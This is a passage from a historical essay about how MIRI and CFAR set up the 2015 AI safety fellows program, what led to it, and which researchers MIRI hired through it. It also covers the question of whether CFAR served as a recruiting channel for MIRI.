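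The two cases show that people who ran MIRIx groups could end up at MIRI's workshops and then on its staff, as MIRI had hoped, but not that MIRIx got them there. Garrabrant was already working on the problem, had met Demski at a Less Wrong meetup and could have visited MIRI through him without any program. MIRI didn't discover him at the May workshop either, since he was already a contractor by then. When Eisenstat held the Waterloo meeting, he could already find flaws in the methods MIRI was studying. Both men organized groups, so their careers are a poor guide to what happened to people who only attended.

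Two hires from about 85 participants would also be a small share, though the 85 presumably include people like Bostrom who weren't looking for a job at MIRI. Vanessa Kosoy may be another case. Kosoy attended the workshop in late May, did paid research for MIRI that year and was a contact for the MIRIx group in Tel Aviv. But MIRI's list of contacts is undated, so the group may have come later. The workshop lists give people's employers and universities but not their MIRIx groups, so it's impossible to tell how many of the 40 came through the program.

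### Did MIRIx lead to the fellows program?

No known document from MIRI or CFAR cites MIRIx as a reason for starting the fellows program. MIRI's review of the previous year, published in March 2015, described MIRIx and the coming summer workshops at some length but did not mention the program, which began less than four months later. MIRI also did not list a longer course among the purposes of MIRIx.

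The introductory workshops were closer to the program in time and aim. Four took place before it and two after, so they were as much its contemporaries as its forerunners. They did not grow out of the program either, since MIRI was already inviting people to them in March. Garrabrant went from a MIRIx group to an introductory workshop and then to the fellows program within 15 months, which shows that the three drew on some of the same people.

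## Why did MIRI and CFAR start a three-week program in 2015, and who ran it?

Salamon announced the fellows program on Less Wrong on April 28, 2015, according to Rice and Naik's timeline. She invited applications for a course that CFAR would run for MIRI from July 7 to 26.

### What had changed in a year

Nate Soares gave MIRI's fullest explanation in mid-July, a week into the program. He had just taken over from Muehlhauser, and June was his first month as executive director (Bensinger 2015, *July 2015 Newsletter*).

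Soares opened MIRI's *An Astounding Year* with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had come out the previous summer. By his count, fewer than five people were working full-time on AI alignment when the book came out. A year later, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman were all citing it.

Soares dated the turning point to January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference on the future of AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The guests included Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, and the presidents of two major AI societies. Soares expected to have to defend the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk, but found that people quickly agreed there were hard problems ahead. Many signed an open letter on research priorities, and Musk gave $10 million for research grants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* puts the first round of grants at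 about $6 million.

Soares wrote that after the conference MIRI "started gearing up for growth". It set up the six introductory workshops and worked with CFAR to create the fellows program, which was meant to help computer scientists and mathematicians contribute to alignment research. The workshops and the program were both supposed to "loosen our talent bottleneck". MIRI had three researchers, presumably Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and LaVictoire, since Soares had moved into management.

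He posted this the day before a fundraiser, so he had a reason to play up the momentum. According to Bourgon, MIRI's plans to grow began somewhat earlier, with signs of rising interest in 2014, and the conference was a reason to speed up those plans.

The new grant money probably mattered less than the new interest. FLI published its grant recommendations on July 1, two months after Salamon's announcement, so at most MIRI could have started the program expecting grant money. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* gives MIRI's share as $299,310, with $250,000 for three years of research and the rest for a forecasting project.

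The talent bottleneck is better supported. Soares later told CFAR (2017) that if any one of the researchers who joined MIRI between 2013 and 2016 had not done so, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team, because nobody else was available. Money also limited hiring. In July 2015 MIRI could afford one more researcher, or possibly two, while keeping a year's expenses in reserve.

### "A last-minute idea"

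An organizer called the program "a last-minute idea" in a reply to readers under the announcement. The organizers had considered waiting until 2016 but thought it better to get started. This is compatible with Soares's account if MIRI had wanted to grow since January but didn't choose the program as a way to do so until the spring. Such a late decision would also explain why MIRI's review of March 2015 didn't mention the program.

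The organizer added that nobody could have planned the program a year earlier, because AI risk had since entered the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming like cranks. One reader doubted this, guessing that most people who wanted to come had been interested before the subject became respectable. The organizer replied that many mathematicians who would have been harder to attract before were now interested and had applied, and that a program for MIRI now did less harm to CFAR's brand and its appeal to a wide audience.

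CFAR had some reason to worry about its image. Its standard workshops no longer covered AI safety, and it was selling them to people who might not care about the subject. One satisfied customer later told CFAR that they had attended partly because it was separate from MIRI, or pretended to be.

Other readers objected that few people could take three weeks off at short notice and that most would already have summer plans. The organizer conceded the point but reported that applications looked good. A reader asked whether this meant their number or their quality, since the best candidates were the most likely to have other plans. "Both, actually," the organizer replied. That may well be true, but it doesn't account for people who didn't apply because they were busy.

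At first, the program would go ahead only if CFAR found at least 14 good participants. Someone pointed out that this uncertainty made it hard to turn down a summer internship for the program. The organizers later confirmed that the program would run, and kept accepting applications.

Another reader hoped that CFAR and MIRI would learn to have their last-minute ideas earlier. The organizer blamed the rush partly on poor planning and partly on a willingness to try things, and recalled that the 2011 minicamp had started the same way. The reader still thought an earlier start would have been better, unless the idea made sense only in light of recent information. The organizer had essentially made that case with the argument about the Overton window.

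CFAR agreed because its own main goal for 2015 was to show that it could bring people to the point of doing useful work on an important problem that was short of talent. The fellows program tested this directly, and CFAR mostly dropped its other goals for the year to run it.

This was expensive for CFAR, which held four standard workshops in 2015, down from nine. Its net income from them fell by about $107,000, to $123,000. MIRI covered the costs of the fellows program and paid CFAR a further $85,000 for developing and running it. The fee equaled about two months of CFAR's operating costs and made up for most of the lost income.

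### The first program

The course was free to everyone CFAR invited, and people in exceptional financial need could get help with travel. Applicants signed up for an interview through a two-minute form. CFAR was looking for mathematical talent and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. It expected some participants to know the Sequences or CFAR's techniques well and others to be new to them. Participants would teach one another and split into sections where that made sense.

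The announcement promised to "boost participants as far as possible in four skills". CFAR and MIRI used almost the same words in 2018 in *AI Summer Fellows Program*, the call for a successor program, which lists the skills as follows:

- CFAR's applied rationality, including advanced material from its workshops for alumni
- clear reasoning about the foundations of AI and other philosophically tricky problems, as taught in the Sequences
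- technical forecasting about AI and about ways to intervene, as in *Superintelligence*
- technical alignment research, with crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory

The 2015 list was probably similar, though details may have changed in three years. The crash courses cover the same three topics as the 2015 introductory workshops.

CFAR had to write a lot of new material. It first tested some of it in two workshops at its office: a one-day workshop on applying the style of thinking in the Sequences to daily life and hard problems, and a two-day workshop on applying it to AI risk. The program changed how CFAR taught. Many of the fellows were trying to build models of how minds work, and they insisted on having a model of whatever the instructors were trying to teach.

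CFAR describes the program as "run by CFAR and funded by MIRI", and Bourgon likewise says that MIRI "sponsored" it. Salamon, who wrote the announcement, led CFAR as its executive director and was also a cofounder, according to Kumar (2016) in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*. Rice and Naik leave open whether a $111,757 grant from FLI to CFAR was for the fellows program, but Kumar's page shows that it was for a separate workshop in 2016, for 45 AI students.

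No known document lists the program's instructors. CFAR mentioned its "teaching staff", and some of its established full-time employees probably taught. That October, those employees were Salamon, Galef, Michael Smith, Kenzi Amodei, Dan Keys and Davis Kingsley. They had no workshop to lead during the program, which fell in the six-week gap between the fourth and fifth introductory workshops. MIRI's researchers may have taught too.

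The program took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, but its exact location and the number of participants are uncertain. There were presumably at least 14 participants, given CFAR's condition, and perhaps more, since MIRI called the next year's program, which had 14, a "smaller" version.

CFAR names three of the fellows: Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Eric Bruylant. Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic at Berkeley, had assumed he needed several more years of education before he could contribute to AI safety. He said the program made him realize he didn't need to wait for permission. Bruylant heard about Arbital, a startup building a discussion platform, while he was in the area for the program, and got back in touch in early 2016 about joining it.

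### Critch and other links between the two organizations

Andrew Critch, a CFAR founder who had attended MIRI's workshops in 2013, joined MIRI's research staff in September 2015. He had probably agreed to join before the fellows program was half over. Soares wrote in mid-July that two new researchers had signed on to start in late summer, and only Critch and Jessica Taylor, who started in August, fit that description.

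What Critch did at the program is unclear. That December, a mathematician defended it online by counting the researchers it had produced for MIRI, "excluding myself". The mathematician sounds like Critch, and if it was him, he was presumably at the program in some role.

Most of MIRI's staff had attended a CFAR workshop by January 2017, according to CFAR, and CFAR had helped bring several of them to MIRI. MIRI had wanted to hire Fallenstein, who was reluctant to leave a PhD program. Talking with a CFAR staff member after a workshop in July 2013, Fallenstein worked out the reasons for this reluctance, which turned out to be ones that could be addressed. LaVictoire, who attended a workshop in 2012, guessed that CFAR's existence had raised the chance of his working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%. Taylor spent much of a workshop in January 2015 thinking about her career and decided on MIRI.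 She estimated a 10% to 50% chance that she would otherwise never have joined.

These are people's guesses about their own lives, and CFAR collected them to demonstrate its impact. Even allowing for bias, they make CFAR an obvious partner for MIRI in 2015, since its ordinary workshops had already helped MIRI recruit. CFAR may also have contributed to the conference that prompted the program. Four of FLI's five founders had attended CFAR workshops or a forerunner of them, and one of the four, Max Tegmark, called CFAR "instrumental" in FLI's founding.

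### How the parts fit together in 2016

The second program, in the summer of 2016, is better documented. It lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, who ranged from undergraduates to startup founders and assistant professors. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) divides it into four phases, with two days off:

| Days | Activity |
|---|---|
| 4 | CFAR retreat |
| 1 | rest |
| 2 | course in MIRI's research agenda |
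| 3 | joint work on research topics |
| 1 | rest |
| 3 | forecasting practice, meetings with MIRI researchers, planning of future work and other activities |

(This adds up to 14 days. The other two may have been for arrival and departure.)

MIRI compared the three days of joint work to one of its research workshops. The joint work followed the two-day course, the same order as in the 2013 workshops. CFAR's retreat came before both, so participants had spent four days together before they started on the mathematics.

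This timetable is not a reliable guide to the 2015 program, since that program was four days longer and MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) describes the second as "more focused". By then MIRI also said it was co-running the program, and openly called it a research retreat where staff and potential collaborators could get to know each other.

### Whom MIRI hired

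MIRI's accounts of the first program's results differ slightly. In September 2015, MIRI credited its fundraiser and "summer workshop series" with two upcoming hires, Garrabrant and Bárász. Bourgon later attributed the two job offers to both the workshops and the fellows program. The 2016 announcement credited the program alone with "multiple new hires", and the 2016 recap specified one full-time and two part-time researchers.

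The full-time researcher must be Garrabrant. One of the part-timers is very likely Benson-Tilsen, who became a research associate, paid by MIRI but based at another institution. The other is hard to identify. Bárász is a poor match because MIRI had announced a full-time job for him, and Bourgon's 2016 review still described him as planning to join later, which is probably why the recap leaves him out.

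Bárász seems to have attended the program. Bourgon calls both men attendees of the summer's events, and Bárász is not on MIRI's lists for any of the six introductory workshops, which leaves the fellows program. But MIRI had known him since the first research workshop in November 2012, so it can't have discovered him through the program, though the program may have helped persuade him.

The program's main effect on Garrabrant was also to persuade him. He was already a MIRI contractor, had a year left in graduate school, and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. After the program he committed to MIRI and finished his PhD in five months. He told CFAR that without the program he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoc. The half year mattered a lot because he found the main idea of logical induction only two months after he joined.

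Soares called the program "a resounding success" in which many participants gained new skills. One participant publicly disagreed, saying it wasn't clear that anyone had gained skills, as opposed to hearing new ideas, changing their minds and making friends. The participant argued that these were more than enough to explain the hires. Soares replied that he didn't claim to have developed even the median participant's skills. He would have expected such a program to nudge a few people slightly toward alignment research, so he considered it a resounding success if even one very talented person took up the work because of it. He maintained that at least one of the hires would not have happened without the program.

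The participant's argument about skills was stronger, since Soares largely gave up that claim. Soares's case is stronger on recruitment, though if he meant Garrabrant, he was more certain than Garrabrant himself. CFAR was less satisfied than Soares and felt it had left "a lot of opportunity on the table".

The mathematician, probably Critch, added that several other fellows were willing to join by the end, and that he would have voted to hire them if MIRI had had more money and staff. So the program may have eased MIRI's talent shortage enough that money and staff became the next limit on hiring.

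Open Philanthropy granted CFAR $1,035,000 in 2016 despite doubts about CFAR's management. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* cites the fellows program's apparent success in recruiting for MIRI as one reason for the grant. Open Philanthropy then finished an evaluation of MIRI itself and substantially lowered its estimate of the value of those recruits, though it remained "quite unsure".

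### Was CFAR a recruiting channel for MIRI?

The fellows program changed how some people saw CFAR. In December 2015, after CFAR reported on its year, one reader worried that it was turning from a "rationality enhancer" into a "cult recruitment vehicle". The reader said everything might be fine, but disliked that CFAR combined workshops that led people to MIRI with talk of "deep caring" as part of rationality.

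The question came up again on Less Wrong in October 2021, when a commenter estimated that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years, apart from an ambiguous period during the pandemic, but no longer was. The reply confused another reader, because others in the discussion had insisted that the two organizations were completely different.

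A former CFAR staff member replied that from 2015 to 2018, most of CFAR's effort, programs and teaching had nothing to do with finding people for MIRI, though staff at ordinary workshops did look out for promising candidates. From 2018 to 2020, the staff member said, one of CFAR's most important activities was AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops held partly to find people for MIRI's projects. MIRI paid the workshops' direct expenses and lent researchers to help run them. It later discontinued the research it had been hiring for, which removed much of the reason for the workshops.

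On this account, the 60% estimate is plausible for the later period but too high for the earlier one. CFAR's 2015 calendar supports this, since CFAR also held four standard workshops and a camp for high school students that year. But the staff member made an exception for the fellows program, citing it as an example of the programs CFAR had intended to "funnel promising people toward MIRI".
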